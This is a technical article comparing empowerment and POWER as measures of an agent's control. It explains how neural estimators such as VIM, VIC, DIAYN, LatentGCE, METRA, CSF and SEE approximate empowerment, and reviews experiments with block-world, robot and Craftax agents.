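The empowerment of a lobby with two alcoves depends on whether the horizon is odd or even. The agent must step from the lobby into one of the alcoves and return on the next step. After an odd number of steps it can be in either alcove, so the lobby's empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it is always back in the lobby, so the empowerment is 0 bits. The version of Fork whose moves fail 10 per cent of the time has 0.53 bits at every horizon. An agent that maximizes empowerment would therefore choose the lobby if it looks nine steps ahead and Fork if it looks ten steps ahead.

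*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) notes that short-term and long-term empowerment usually lead to different actions. In the lobby, however, lengthening the horizon by just one step reverses the choice, and adding a second step restores the original.

POWER doesn't alternate in this way. The lobby's POWER is $(\tfrac23+\tfrac12\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, which falls smoothly from 0.67 to 0.58 as $\gamma$ rises. It drops below the unreliable Fork's POWER at $\gamma=0.25$ and stays below it. Discounted empowerment also avoids the alternation. If the future state is drawn from the occupancy measure, starting with the next step, the lobby's empowerment is $1/(1+\gamma)$ bits, and the agent switches from the lobby to Fork only once, at a $\gamma$ of about 0.88.

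Empowerment measured over a short horizon can also miss control that takes several actions to exercise. In an example from Belikov, an agent makes two binary choices and then observes 1 if they differed and 0 if they were the same. Its first choice doesn't affect what it observes at the next step, so at the start its one-step empowerment is zero, while its two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

The other objection from Turner and colleagues is that empowerment doesn't measure control over the states an agent passes through on the way. For example, suppose two houses each have two staircases and two bedrooms. In the first house, each staircase leads to a different bedroom, while in the second, each staircase leads to both. In either house, the agent can be on either staircase after one step and in either bedroom from the second step on, so empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon.

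Suppose there is a reward on the left staircase and another in the right bedroom. In the second house the agent can collect both, but in the first it has to choose between them. POWER is therefore higher for the second house, at 0.667 compared with 0.617 for the first when $\gamma=0.5$.

Discounting doesn't fix this case, because the discounted measure uses a single future state. That state reveals either the staircase or the bedroom but never both, so each house still has 1 bit. Turner and colleagues suggest using the whole path of states as the outcome. Belikov calls this trajectory empowerment and notes that it is never lower than the version that uses only the final state. Trajectory empowerment is 1 bit for the first house and 2 bits for the second.

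However, this repair gives full credit for control over the route even when the route hardly matters. At $\gamma=0.99$ the agent spends nearly all of its discounted future in a bedroom, so the two houses have nearly equal POWER (0.665 and 0.667). Trajectory empowerment still assigns twice as many bits to the second house. An agent using it might accept a worse choice of bedrooms to get a better choice of stairs.

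### Control over things that don't matter

Suppose the one room behind Passage has a lamp, which the agent permanently sets to on or off as it enters. There are now two distinguishable results, so Passage's empowerment rises from 0 to 1 bit, the same as Fork's. Adding such a lamp to each of Hub's rooms would raise Hub's empowerment from 2 bits to 3.

The effect on POWER depends on the reward distribution. Passage's POWER rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if the lit and dark rooms have separate reward draws, but stays at 1/2 if they always have the same reward. In an intermediate case, where each lamp setting adds its own bonus drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.01, being able to choose the setting adds only 0.0017 to POWER.

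With a more elaborate device, the trivial choice can outweigh the important one. If a dial with 32 settings replaces the lamp's switch, Passage has 5 bits of empowerment against Hub's 2, so the empowerment agent prefers one room with a dial to a choice of four rooms. This effect has no limit, as the examples from Ji and colleagues with uneven reward distributions showed.

A POWER agent can make the same mistake. If every brightness level has its own independent reward, Passage's POWER is 32/33, or 0.97, and the POWER agent goes there too. Turner and colleagues' argument about renaming states doesn't prevent this, because it counts each brightness level as a separate state. To keep the dial from affecting POWER, whoever chooses the reward distribution must already know that brightness doesn't matter.

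The problem is worse if the agent can turn the dial again at every step. The room then offers 5 bits per step, so the agent may never leave. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to addictive computer games, which are also responsive and easy to control. A robot with a notebook can likewise gain empowerment by filling it with random symbols, because the page then records which actions it took. Two agents that reply predictably to each other's messages can each gain empowerment from a conversation without content, at 5 bits per exchange if there are 32 possible messages.

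Belikov's proposed energy limit would interrupt the camping, because a low battery would make the agent's movements unreliable and so lower its empowerment. But it wouldn't necessarily change what the agent does with a full battery. If a charge lasts 20 steps and the trip to recharge takes 5, an agent that returns to the toy each time still spends 80 per cent of its time there.

Other agents might also help by interfering with the toy or competing for it, but not if they behave predictably or settle into each keeping its own toy.

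A longer horizon weakens the attraction. Suppose a dead-end corridor adjoins the room with the dial, and the agent can move freely between them. With a one-step horizon, empowerment is 1 bit in the corridor and at least 5 bits in the room, so the agent has a strong reason to stay in the room. With discounted empowerment at $\gamma=0.99$, the corridor scores within a tenth of a bit of 5, since the agent can soon reach and set the dial. A small incentive to do something else would then be enough to get the agent out of the room, though it would still have a reason to stay nearby.

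### The case for empowerment

Many of these examples are deliberately awkward. In more regular environments, empowerment often identifies states that are useful for a wide range of tasks. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) reports that maximising empowerment places an agent approximately where the expected distance to a randomly chosen goal is smallest. Such a state also has high POWER if the reward is in a single state chosen at random, so the two agents should end up in similar places in these environments.

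The evidence comes from simple simulated worlds. Salge and colleagues report that in the ten-by-ten maze, cells with more empowerment were closer on average to all the others. A similar relationship appeared in later experiments with randomly generated networks and with a grid containing a box the agent could push. It did not hold in the box world when the box was beyond the agent's horizon. Salge and colleagues say it isn't known in general when the relationship holds, but they suspect the environment has to be fairly uniform.

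The defender can also answer the lamp objection by changing what counts as an outcome. If the sensor doesn't register brightness, the lit and dark rooms are the same outcome and Passage goes back to 0 bits. This has the same effect as a reward distribution that always gives the two rooms equal rewards. Either way, the designer has to decide that brightness is irrelevant.

Designers can use this choice to steer an agent. Salge and colleagues suggest calculating empowerment from a location sensor alone if you want an agent to concentrate on changing its location. Ji and colleagues made a similar choice when they counted only the inventory in Crafter. Neither choice specifies a task, but you can infer a good deal from each about which tasks the designer has in mind.

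A designer can more easily give something a little weight with rewards, as with the lamp bonus of at most 0.01, but a noisy sensor can do something similar. If the sensor misreports the lamp 11 per cent of the time, the lamp adds half a bit of empowerment instead of a whole one. Belikov recommends adding noise to observations to keep empowerment finite, since it is infinite when an agent's actions vary continuously and the agent can observe their effects with perfect precision.

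Changing the sensor doesn't settle the gamble between the two doors, however, because the rooms in that example are all distinct and all matter. The disagreement comes from the logarithm. Dropping the logarithm and comparing the effective number of options, $2^{\mathfrak E}$, would make the agent even more willing to gamble, since the average is 8.5 for the right door and 3 for the left. Anyone who prefers the three certain rooms has to say how quickly extra options lose value, which is a claim about rewards.

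### When both measures point the wrong way

Empowerment and POWER can also agree and still be poor guides, partly because both assume the agent can use every option it has. Turner and colleagues observe that some choice of numbers would win you the lottery, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win it.

In one example, an agent has an astronomical number of buttons. In the first state, half of the buttons lead to one room and half to another. In the second state, one button leads to a third room, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. The second state has more empowerment (1.58 bits against 1) and more POWER (3/4 against 2/3). But an agent that learns by trying buttons will almost certainly never find the two special ones, so for that agent the second state is worth only 1/2, while the first is still worth 2/3.

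Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of POWER that averages over the policies an agent would actually follow for each reward function, so its value depends on what the agent has learned so far. Effective empowerment is similar, but it measures in bits what a particular set of skills achieves.

Turner and colleagues prove that even with full knowledge of the environment, the action that leads to more POWER can be suboptimal for most reward functions. In their example, as $\gamma$ approaches 1, one action leads to a state whose POWER approaches 3/4 and the other to a state whose POWER approaches 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and the second for two thirds.

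A small extension of Fork reproduces these figures. Suppose the agent can go directly to Fork or go to a lounge first. It can stay in the lounge indefinitely or continue to Fork, but it can't return to the lounge. The lounge has its own reward, drawn in the same way as the rewards of Fork's two rooms. The agent can end up in any of three places from the lounge, but only two from Fork. At any horizon longer than one step, the lounge has 2 bits of empowerment and Fork has 1.

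But the lounge is equally likely to have the highest, the middle or the lowest of the three rewards. In two tasks out of three, the best reward is in one of Fork's rooms, and stopping in the lounge only delays the agent by a step.

If the agent goes to the lounge when it should have gone straight to Fork, it loses 0.375 on average, but only once. If it goes to Fork when it should have stayed in the lounge, it loses an average of 0.25 on every step from then on. An agent that doesn't know its task and has a long future ahead should therefore choose the lounge, which both measures rate higher. If it already knows that the best reward is in one of Fork's rooms, it should go straight there, because the lounge's extra options are of no use to it.

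## Estimating empowerment in large environments

All the comparisons so far used exact scores. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes them by going through every action sequence and outcome, and it needs the world's transition probabilities. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) gives the amount of computation as proportional to $N^KS^2$ for $N$ actions, a horizon of $K$ steps and $S$ states. Adding one movable box to a room of 20 by 20 cells raises the number of states from 400 to 159,600, which multiplies the computation by about 159,000. If the agent sees only a black-and-white picture of the room with one pixel per cell, there are $2^{400}$ possible pictures.

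An agent that seeks empowerment must also solve a separate maximisation problem for every state it might enter. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) knew of no efficient method for arbitrary dynamics. Researchers instead use neural-network estimates, most of which rely on the same inequality.

### The variational bound

Let $Z$ be the agent's choice, either a sequence of actions or the label of a skill. The mutual information between $Z$ and the later state $S'$ compares the probability of a choice before and after one sees its result:

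$$I(Z;S'\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(z\mid s',s)}{p(z\mid s)}\right]$$

The agent sets $p(z\mid s)$ itself. The difficult part is $p(z\mid s',s)$, the probability that the agent made choice $z$ given that it ended up in $s'$, because this depends on every other choice that might have led there. The variational approach replaces it with $q(z\mid s',s)$, the output of a neural network called a decoder, which learns to predict the choice from the start and the result. The mutual information then splits into two terms:

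$$I(Z;S'\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{q(z\mid s',s)}{p(z\mid s)}\right]+\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid s',s)\,\|\,q(z\mid s',s)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the decoder's. It is never negative, so the first term is a lower bound on the mutual information, and equals it if the decoder is perfect. Mohamed and Rezende took this bound from work by David Barber and Felix Agakov. The agent can estimate the bound from experience alone, by making choices, recording where it ends up and averaging the logarithm.

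Suppose an agent at Fork picks each door half the time and every move succeeds, so the true value is 1 bit. A decoder that assigns 90 per cent probability to the correct door yields a bound of $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.85 bits. An untrained decoder that assigns it 50 per cent yields 0, and one that assigns it 10 per cent yields −2.32 bits. Overconfidence also lowers the bound. If moves fail 10 per cent of the time, the best decoder assigns 90 per cent to the door that matches the room, which yields the true value of 0.53 bits. A decoder that assigns that door 99 per cent yields 0.32 bits.

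The quantity inside the average, $\log_2 q-\log_2 p$, is a single number for each attempt, so it can serve as a reward. Training then alternates between updating the decoder to predict skills from their results and updating the skills to produce results from which the decoder can identify them.

For example, suppose there are four equally likely skills at Hub. Skills 1 and 2 open the same door, and skills 3 and 4 each open a door of their own. In the room that skills 1 and 2 both reach, a well-trained decoder gives each of them a probability of 50 per cent, so each earns $\log_2(0.5/0.25)$, or 1 bit. Skills 3 and 4 earn 2 bits each. The average reward of 1.5 bits equals the mutual information, and it would rise to 2 bits if skill 2 opened the fourth door instead and the decoder learned the change.

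### From action sequences to skills

Mohamed and Rezende applied the bound to the original, open-loop definition of empowerment, in a method now known as VIM. The method takes as input the images before and after a five-step action sequence, and the actions themselves. The decoder predicts the sequence one action at a time, so its computation grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially.

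For a fixed decoder, the best distribution over action sequences has an explicit form. If $u(s,a)$ is the average of $\log_2 q(a\mid s',s)$ over the results of sequence $a$, the probability of $a$ should be proportional to $2^{u(s,a)}$. The estimate of empowerment is the logarithm of the sum of these terms:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)\approx\log_2\sum_a 2^{u(s,a)}$$

At Hub, a perfect decoder always identifies the door, so $u$ is 0 for all four doors, the sum is 4 and the estimate is 2 bits. If Fork's left door has a second button, the decoder cannot distinguish which of the two left buttons the agent pressed, so it gives each a probability of one half. The sum is then $\tfrac12+\tfrac12+1=2$ and the estimate is 1 bit, which is the exact value.

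Adding up the terms for all action sequences would again take exponential time, so Mohamed and Rezende train another network to output the logarithm of the sum directly from the state. They compared its output with exact values in worlds of up to 400 states. In a two-room world, the correlation was 1.00 and the $R^2$ was 0.90, which suggests that the network ranked the cells almost perfectly although its values were slightly off. An agent that only has to choose between states mainly needs the ranking. VIM estimates potential empowerment, and a separate rule moves the agent to the neighbouring state with the highest estimate.

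Open-loop empowerment, which assumes the agent follows a fixed sequence of actions, gives misleading scores in noisy environments. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) shows this with a grid in which a narrow corridor leads to an open square. The square's cells alternate like those of a chessboard. On half of them only left and right moves are safe, and on the other half only up and down moves are. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Moves also sometimes fail and leave the agent in place, so an agent that follows a fixed plan soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. Open-loop empowerment is therefore low in the square and falls as the horizon grows, and an agent guided by it would stay in the corridor. An agent that observes its cell before each step can move around the square safely and reach more of it the longer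 it walks.

Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) replaces action sequences with skills that react to the current state and decide when to stop. A decoder predicts the skill from the first and last states, and the agent receives $\log q-\log p$ at the end, where $q$ is the probability the decoder assigns to the skill and $p$ is the probability of choosing it. One experiment used 30 skills, which limits the lower bound on empowerment to $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9 bits.

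A second version removes this cap by treating the actions as the choice. One network picks each action, another predicts it given the final observation, and the reward is the sum of the differences between their log-probabilities. In a four-room grid of 25 by 25 cells, agents with 25 steps achieved the equivalent of about 403 distinguishable destinations. When the environment pushed the agent at random after every step, the figure was 45.9 for an agent that could react to the pushes and 4.7 for one that could not. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later showed that this reward is biased in random environments, so training can converge below the maximum.

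VIC can also learn how often to choose each skill. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, found that this led it to choose the more varied skills more often. Only those skills then received further training, and soon the algorithm was using only a handful. Their own method, DIAYN, keeps all skills equally likely. Its decoder looks at every state along the way, not just the last, and the objective includes a bonus for random behaviour:

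$$I(S;Z)+H(A\mid S,Z)$$

A skill that acts randomly and still has to be recognisable must keep away from the places other skills visit, though DIAYN allows skills to overlap in some places. In one test, every skill started in a hallway it had to pass through, where the decoder could not tell the skills apart and the reward was close to zero. The skills learned to leave the hallway because they could separate in the room beyond it.

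### Assuming the shape of the channel

Another group of methods avoids the decoder. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that guaranteeing a lower bound on mutual information takes exponentially many samples if one assumes nothing about the distribution. They therefore assume a simple form for the channel, in which the outcome is linear in the agent's actions $A$, with Gaussian noise $\eta$ on top:

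$$S'=G(s)\,A+\eta$$

The matrix $G(s)$ can depend on the starting state in any way. Few environments have this form, so networks map states and action sequences to internal vectors that approximately have it. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* develops this into a method called LatentGCE, which trains the networks to reconstruct the original states and actions from the vectors and to predict the later state from the earlier one.

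The capacity of such a channel has a known formula. If the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, it is

$$\max_{\sum_i p_i=P}\ \frac12\sum_i\log_2(1+\lambda_i p_i)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ (a squared singular value of $G$) measures how strongly the agent can move the outcome in direction $i$, and $p_i$ is the amount of its fixed total effort $P$ that it puts into that direction. For two directions with strengths 4 and 1 and $P = 1$, the best split is 0.875 and 0.125, which gives 1.17 bits. If $P$ is 0.75 or less, all the effort goes to the stronger direction and the weaker one adds nothing. This way of finding the best split is called water-filling. LatentGCE applies it at each state the agent visits and uses the result as a reward, so it estimates potential, open-loop empowerment.

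*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* reports that estimators based on the variational bound recover the correct empowerment map in simple systems but not in more complicated ones. The paper proposes a competing method, but a later comparison supports this finding. For *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues reimplemented VIM and LatentGCE and tested them on a pendulum and on a ball in a box. LatentGCE correctly gave the highest scores to the upright pendulum and the centre of the box, and VIM did not. They ran each method only once per system and had to rebuild parts of both, since neither has complete public code.

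Tiomkin and colleagues calculate the matrix from the equations of motion instead of learning it, so their method requires knowing those equations. They assume that the agent's pushes are weak and work out how much a small push now changes the state later. Empowerment is high wherever the system amplifies small pushes. This helps explain why empowerment-seeking agents balance poles, since an upright pole amplifies a small push.

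### Contrastive classifiers and distance travelled

More recent methods describe a skill by a vector of numbers instead of a label, so there are infinitely many skills and a decoder cannot list a probability for each. A contrastive classifier avoids this by picking the true skill out of a list. It gives a score $f(s,s_+,z)$ to each combination of starting state, later state and skill. In training, the list contains the skill the agent actually used and others drawn at random, and the algorithm adjusts the network until the true skill stands out. With $K$ skills on the list, the estimate is

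$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(s,s_+,z)-\ln\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(s,s_+,z_j)}\right]$$

This is also a lower bound on the mutual information. Because the true skill is one of the $K$, the estimate cannot exceed $\ln K$ nats, which is 10 bits for a list of 1,024.

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, and several later methods build on one simple form of score:

$$f=z\cdot\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)$$

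Here $\phi$ is a learned map from states to vectors, and the skill $z$ is a direction in that vector space. Over a series of steps, the rewards add up to the dot product of $z$ and the total displacement, so the agent is rewarded for its net movement in the skill's direction, and back-and-forth movements cancel out. Contrastive successor features (CSF, 2025) trains the map with a contrastive classifier that identifies skills from single steps.

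CSF uses the score alone as the agent's reward. It leaves out the logarithm that the estimate subtracts, because that term discourages exploration. A line with two skills, $+1$ and $-1$, shows why. Suppose the agent has moved $x$ units in the direction of its skill. The score alone is $x$, which keeps growing with distance. With the subtraction, the reward in bits is

$$\log_2\frac{2}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

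The second reward is 0.82 at one unit and 0.97 at two. It never exceeds 1 because there are only two skills to tell apart, so an agent trained on it has little reason to go further than two units. An agent trained on the first reward learns to travel far, but its average reward no longer estimates any mutual information.

Recent work on skill learning builds on METRA and CSF, while VIC and DIAYN are mainly of historical interest. VIM and LatentGCE estimate potential empowerment and now serve as baselines for newer methods. One of these, SEE (Ji et al., 2026), adapts CSF to measure empowerment.

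### Exercising control and seeking options

| Method | Learns from | What it optimises | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIM | Images before and after a fixed number of steps, and the actions | Variational bound over action sequences | Potential empowerment, open-loop |
| VIC | Skill, first state and last state | Variational bound over skills | Effective empowerment from the starting state |
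| DIAYN | Skill and every state visited | Variational bound, plus a bonus for random actions | Effective empowerment from the usual starting states |
| LatentGCE | States before and after, and the actions | Accuracy of a linear model with noise, then its capacity | Potential empowerment, open-loop |
| METRA and CSF | Skill and single steps | Distance travelled in the skill's direction on a learned map | Skills that exercise control, but no estimate in bits |
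| SEE | Skill, starting state and a later state | Contrastive bound over skills, then a second policy that seeks high estimates | Approximate lower bound on potential empowerment, closed-loop |

Eysenbach and colleagues describe DIAYN as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are skills. Ji and colleagues point out in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that recent papers do not always specify which kind of empowerment they use. Skill discovery maximises only effective empowerment, like a hiker who learns many trails down a mountain but not how to reach the peak.

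In the three-branch world, seven skills that begin at Start can each learn to end in a different room, which achieves the maximum of 2.81 bits. Four of them pass through Hub, two through Fork and one through Passage. Training has succeeded completely, but it has not taught the agent that Hub is a better place to be than Passage. If every episode began at Passage instead, the seven skills would all do the same thing and achieve 0 bits. The reward would give the agent no incentive to start elsewhere, because skills cannot change the starting state.

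To seek options, an agent needs a score for every state and a policy that is rewarded with that score. Gregor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an agent should head for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning, not those where it has the most control now, but their experiments trained only the skills. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) compared later skill-learning methods with the original definition of empowerment, traced their known weaknesses to departures from it, and urged researchers to return to it. SEE does so by averaging the value of randomly chosen skills from each state and rewarding a second policy with that average.

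### How estimates go wrong

A lower bound on empowerment is valid for a single state, but comparing the lower bounds of two states can be misleading. Suppose a decoder is fully trained at Fork but has seen little of Hub, where it gives the correct one of four skills a probability of only 45 per cent. The estimate is then 0.85 bits for Hub and 1 bit for Fork, so the agent wrongly chooses Fork. Using too few skills can also hide the difference. With only two skills, no state can score more than 1 bit, so Hub and Fork tie even if the decoder is perfect.

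An estimate can also be too high. The bound holds for an average over new experience, but a large network can memorise its training examples. At Passage, four skills all lead to the same room, so the true value is 0 bits. If the agent's sensors are slightly noisy, each visit produces a unique reading, and a decoder that has memorised which skill went with which reading will give an estimate of 2 bits on its training data.

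In other cases the estimate is correct but the skills are trivial. Eysenbach and colleagues warned in 2018 that a slight difference between states is enough to make two skills distinguishable. Ji and colleagues ran into both problems with a simulated four-legged robot described by 42 numbers, including its joint angles. The version of their classifier closest to the definition of empowerment, which conditioned on the exact starting state, overfitted to small disturbances. Its estimates were high although the robot did nothing of interest. Replacing METRA's simple scoring function with a more flexible one made training less stable and behaviour worse across the environments tested. A more powerful decoder can therefore be a worse source of reward, even though a better decoder tightens the bound in theory.

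In a continuous world without noise, tiny differences between states can raise empowerment without limit, so every method has to impose a limit. VIM restricts how widely the agent may spread its probability over action sequences. LatentGCE assumes a fixed level of noise and a fixed effort budget. Ji and colleagues add random noise to the states before the classifier receives them, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the four-legged robot and 0.01 for a robot gripper that moves blocks. They add none in Crafter, where the classifier receives only the inventory. Like the choice of sensor, these settings determine which differences count toward empowerment.

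Estimates also depend on the experience the agent has already collected. In the example with four skills at Hub, suppose skill 2 tries the fourth door for the first time. The decoder has not been trained on that room and gives each skill a probability of 25 per cent, so the reward is 0. Sharing a door with skill 1 gives a reward of 1 bit, so the agent goes back to sharing, although the fourth door would give 2 bits once the decoder had learned to recognise it. Gregor and colleagues reported this problem with the first version of VIC, which organised familiar regions well but seldom explored new ones. The reward also changed constantly as the decoder learned. Training failed when they replaced a simple linear model with neural networks, and it worked again only after they alternated between training the skills with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the skills fixed.

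DIAYN's bonus for random actions and CSF's reward for distance both make new places more attractive. A related weakness of LatentGCE is that its model is reliable only where the agent has tried many different action sequences. Ji and colleagues note that trying enough sequences becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows.

Training on old data causes a different error. If two skills at Fork swap doors during training, the stored records show each skill behind each door about equally often. A classifier trained on all the records can't tell the skills apart and gives an estimate near 0, although the current skills still achieve 1 bit. Ji and colleagues therefore train the classifier only on recent episodes, while the critics in their robot experiments learn from a store of up to 10 million steps. In each episode, their agent first follows the option-seeking policy and then starts a skill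 wherever it has arrived, so the classifier trains on data from the states that policy tends to reach.

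## What agents trained on these rewards do

Researchers expected agents that seek empowerment to stay alive, gather resources, use tools and change their surroundings, because each of these keeps more outcomes reachable. For years they could check this only in small environments. An agent that balanced a pole on a cart in 2008 relied on a complete simulation of the cart. Later agents learned a model of a pendulum's motion from data and used it to control the pendulum, and Salge and colleagues mention a similar experiment with a physical robot.

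### Rebuilding a block world

The block world that Salge and colleagues built in 2014 resembles a tiny Minecraft. The agent can climb one block at a time and carry one block of earth. Its twelve actions include walking in four directions, picking up or putting down a block in any of the six neighbouring cells, destroying the block it carries, and doing nothing.

With twelve actions, there are about 15 quadrillion possible fifteen-step sequences, so the program tries only 1,000 random ones from each state that the agent could enter next. It uses an exact model of the world and counts the different cells where the agent ends up. The agent then takes the action with the highest count. Only the agent's own final position matters, so moving a block doesn't raise the count unless it changes where the agent can go.

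Agents with three different bodies followed this rule. Each spent 1,000 turns in a shaft three cells wide, three cells long and eight levels high, with earth filling the lowest five levels. The standard agent usually dug down and used the earth to build staircases to the higher levels. An agent that could fly did not need staircases, so it dug out the middle of the shaft and destroyed the blocks. Each of these two agents produced a world that offered more empowerment to its own type of body than to the other's.

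An agent that could not climb mostly stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of a hole. Its score still included the cells it could reach by digging, so it preserved options it would never use. Salge and co-authors point to a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only states from which the agent could return.

In another world, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the land. An agent next to lava died, and its actions had no further effect. Nearly every agent immediately fetched a block of earth, put it over the stream and crossed. The agents compared only the states one step away, so they never planned a bridge. Holding a block increased the number of cells they could reach over the next fifteen steps, and putting the block over the lava increased that number again.

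Finally, the researchers let lava spread across the ground from one corner, advancing every five turns. At first every action left about 55 to 65 cells within reach, so sampling noise determined what the agent did. As the lava approached, the differences between actions grew. Most agents built a small island and stood on it. Others dug tunnels and sealed the entrance, or held the lava back with a dam and a trench. In about 50 trials no agent touched the lava. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a large penalty for touching lava would probably also have kept an agent alive, but it would have had no reason to dig tunnels.

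These agents did not learn. They had a perfect model of a small, deterministic world, and the sampling method does not carry over directly to noisy worlds.

### How SEE divides the work

Ji and colleagues moved to much larger environments in *Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026). Their algorithm, SEE ("Skills Estimate Empowerment"), trains two policies. The option-seeking policy goes to states where many different skills are available, and the skill policy carries out the skills.

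1. The option-seeking policy acts for the first 100 steps.
2. The algorithm draws a skill at random, and the skill policy carries it out for the rest of the episode. This takes 300 steps in the robot environments and up to 900 in a survival game.
3. A contrastive classifier like the one in CSF learns to identify the skill from its starting state and a later state, and its score is the basis of the skill policy's reward.
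4. For each state that the option-seeking policy visits, the algorithm averages the predicted reward of eight random skills starting there. This average is the option-seeking policy's reward.

In the three-branch world with waiting, the option-seeking policy would learn to wait at Hub, as the one-step empowerment agent does, and the skills would learn to open different doors. SEE ends the wait after a time the designers set, then runs a random skill, so the agent uses its options without pursuing any particular goal.

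Like CSF, SEE needs the classifier's raw score for exploration, but it also needs the subtracted logarithm to estimate empowerment. Ji and co-authors therefore use the raw score for the first 30 per cent of training, phase in the subtraction over the next 50 per cent, and apply it in full for the last 20 per cent.

### A walking robot, a ball and three cubes

In one environment, a simulated four-legged robot is in a walled arena with a ball. Ji and colleagues ran two versions with different definitions of an outcome. When an outcome included all 42 numbers describing the robot and the ball, the option-seeking policy walked from a corner to the middle of the arena and stayed there, and the skills then spread out in different directions. When an outcome included only the ball's position, the robot started four fifths of the way from its usual corner to the ball. The policy walked the rest of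 the way, and the skills kicked and dribbled the ball in different directions.

The other robot environment, BuilderBench, has a gripper and three cubes in the corner of a walled area. Only the cubes' positions counted. The option-seeking policy moved the gripper behind the cubes and kept it there, and the skills knocked the cubes in different directions.

The older estimators VIM and LatentGCE did worse in all of these environments. When all 42 numbers counted, the robot barely moved. When only the ball counted, neither method reliably brought the robot close to it, and when LatentGCE did, the robot kicked the ball into a corner, where there is less room to move it. In BuilderBench, both methods disturbed the cubes but did not stay near them. Ji and co-authors used their own implementations of both methods, and VIM was unstable even after they shortened its horizon to 30 steps. They ran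 SEE and LatentGCE with five random seeds (independent training runs) and VIM with three.

### A survival game

The largest test used Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter. The agent sees only its surroundings, described by 1,345 numbers, and chooses among 17 actions. The game records 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe, sleeping and defeating a zombie. SEE receives no reward for them, and the researchers count them only to measure what the agent does.

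After about a billion training steps, the agent consistently unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode, averaged over five seeds. Ji and colleagues put the best earlier result for an agent without a task reward at about 5.5 with the same reported number of steps. However, SEE's total leaves out the roughly 0.9 extra simulator steps it uses per ordinary step to copy states from an episode and try new skills from them.

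In one episode the researchers show in detail, the option-seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword within its 100 steps. From there, different skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, build a furnace, plant a sapling, sleep through the night or defeat an enemy. In other episodes the agent dodged and killed zombies and skeletons. Early in training it also surrounded itself at night with plants and crafting tables, which the researchers call a house.

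The achievement counts come from all five seeds, but the examples of tool use, survival and the house come from one seed each. For changes to the environment, Ji and co-authors also show selected episodes from the other four seeds. They do not report how often the agent builds a house or whether the house keeps enemies out.

A comparison agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive learned to survive but not to craft anything complex. The paper describes this result in words and gives no figures. The result suggests that the crafting comes from the empowerment reward, but survival may have a simpler explanation. The option-seeking policy's reward is normally positive on average and stops when the agent dies, so living longer increases its total reward whatever the reward measures.

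### Which parts of SEE matter

The researchers changed one part of the algorithm at a time, including the classifier. In the game, a strict version of the classifier learns only from skills that start in copied states, which follows the definition of empowerment. In the robot environments, where the strict version tends to overfit, a looser one learns from any pair of earlier and later states in an episode.

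| Change | Robot environments | Survival game |
|---|---|---|
| Train the two policies in separate episodes | The option-seeking policy ends far from the middle of the arena and from the cubes | Few achievements |
| Use the strict classifier for the robots and the loose one in the game | With all 42 numbers, the robot hardly moves | Many achievements, but the empowerment estimate collapses |
| Use a more flexible scoring function | The ball visits 280 of the arena's 576 cells, compared with 539 | Worse behaviour |
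| Never subtract the logarithm | Little difference | More than 9 achievements, but the reward no longer gives a lower bound |
| Subtract the logarithm from the start | Little difference | Far fewer achievements |

Skills clearly benefit from starting where the option-seeking policy ends up. Otherwise, they learn what they can do from the usual starting position, and their estimates for other places are poor.

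The game results are harder to interpret because achievements do not reliably track estimated empowerment. The variant with the most achievements uses a reward that no longer estimates empowerment, and the loose classifier also produces many achievements while its empowerment estimate collapses. Much of the progress may come from the raw score, which rewards skills for being as different as possible, and the search for empowered states may add less than the headline result suggests.

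The timing supports the same conclusion. SEE has phased in only 40 per cent of the subtraction by one billion steps. If "early in training" means the first 600 million steps, the agent built its houses before the subtraction began.

### How much the inventory explains

In the game, Ji and colleagues counted only the agent's inventory as an outcome. The classifier receives 12 numbers, for six kinds of material and six tools, while the policies still receive the full observation. Of the game's 22 achievements, 16 directly change these numbers. Six are for collecting a material, six for making a tool, and four for placing an object, which uses up materials. The six achievements that don't are for eating, drinking, sleeping and defeating enemies.

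The gathering is not trivial, because SEE rewards an agent for being able to bring about many different inventories, not for carrying a lot. An agent with no wood and no tree nearby will have much the same inventory whichever skill it picks. If it is instead beside a crafting table with just enough wood for one tool, it can make a sword, make a pickaxe or keep the wood, and these three options give it 1.58 bits of empowerment. Collecting wood before choosing what to make is the kind of behaviour the theory predicts. The classifier's horizon also averages only about 20 steps, which favours materials the agent can use soon.

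But the choice of outcomes determines which options the agent gathers. In the ball experiment, the robot ignored the ball and went to the middle of the arena when all 42 numbers counted, including the ball's position. It sought out the ball only when nothing but the ball's position counted. Ji and co-authors report game results only for the inventory, so we can't tell from them whether an agent that counted its position, or the whole screen, would collect wood.

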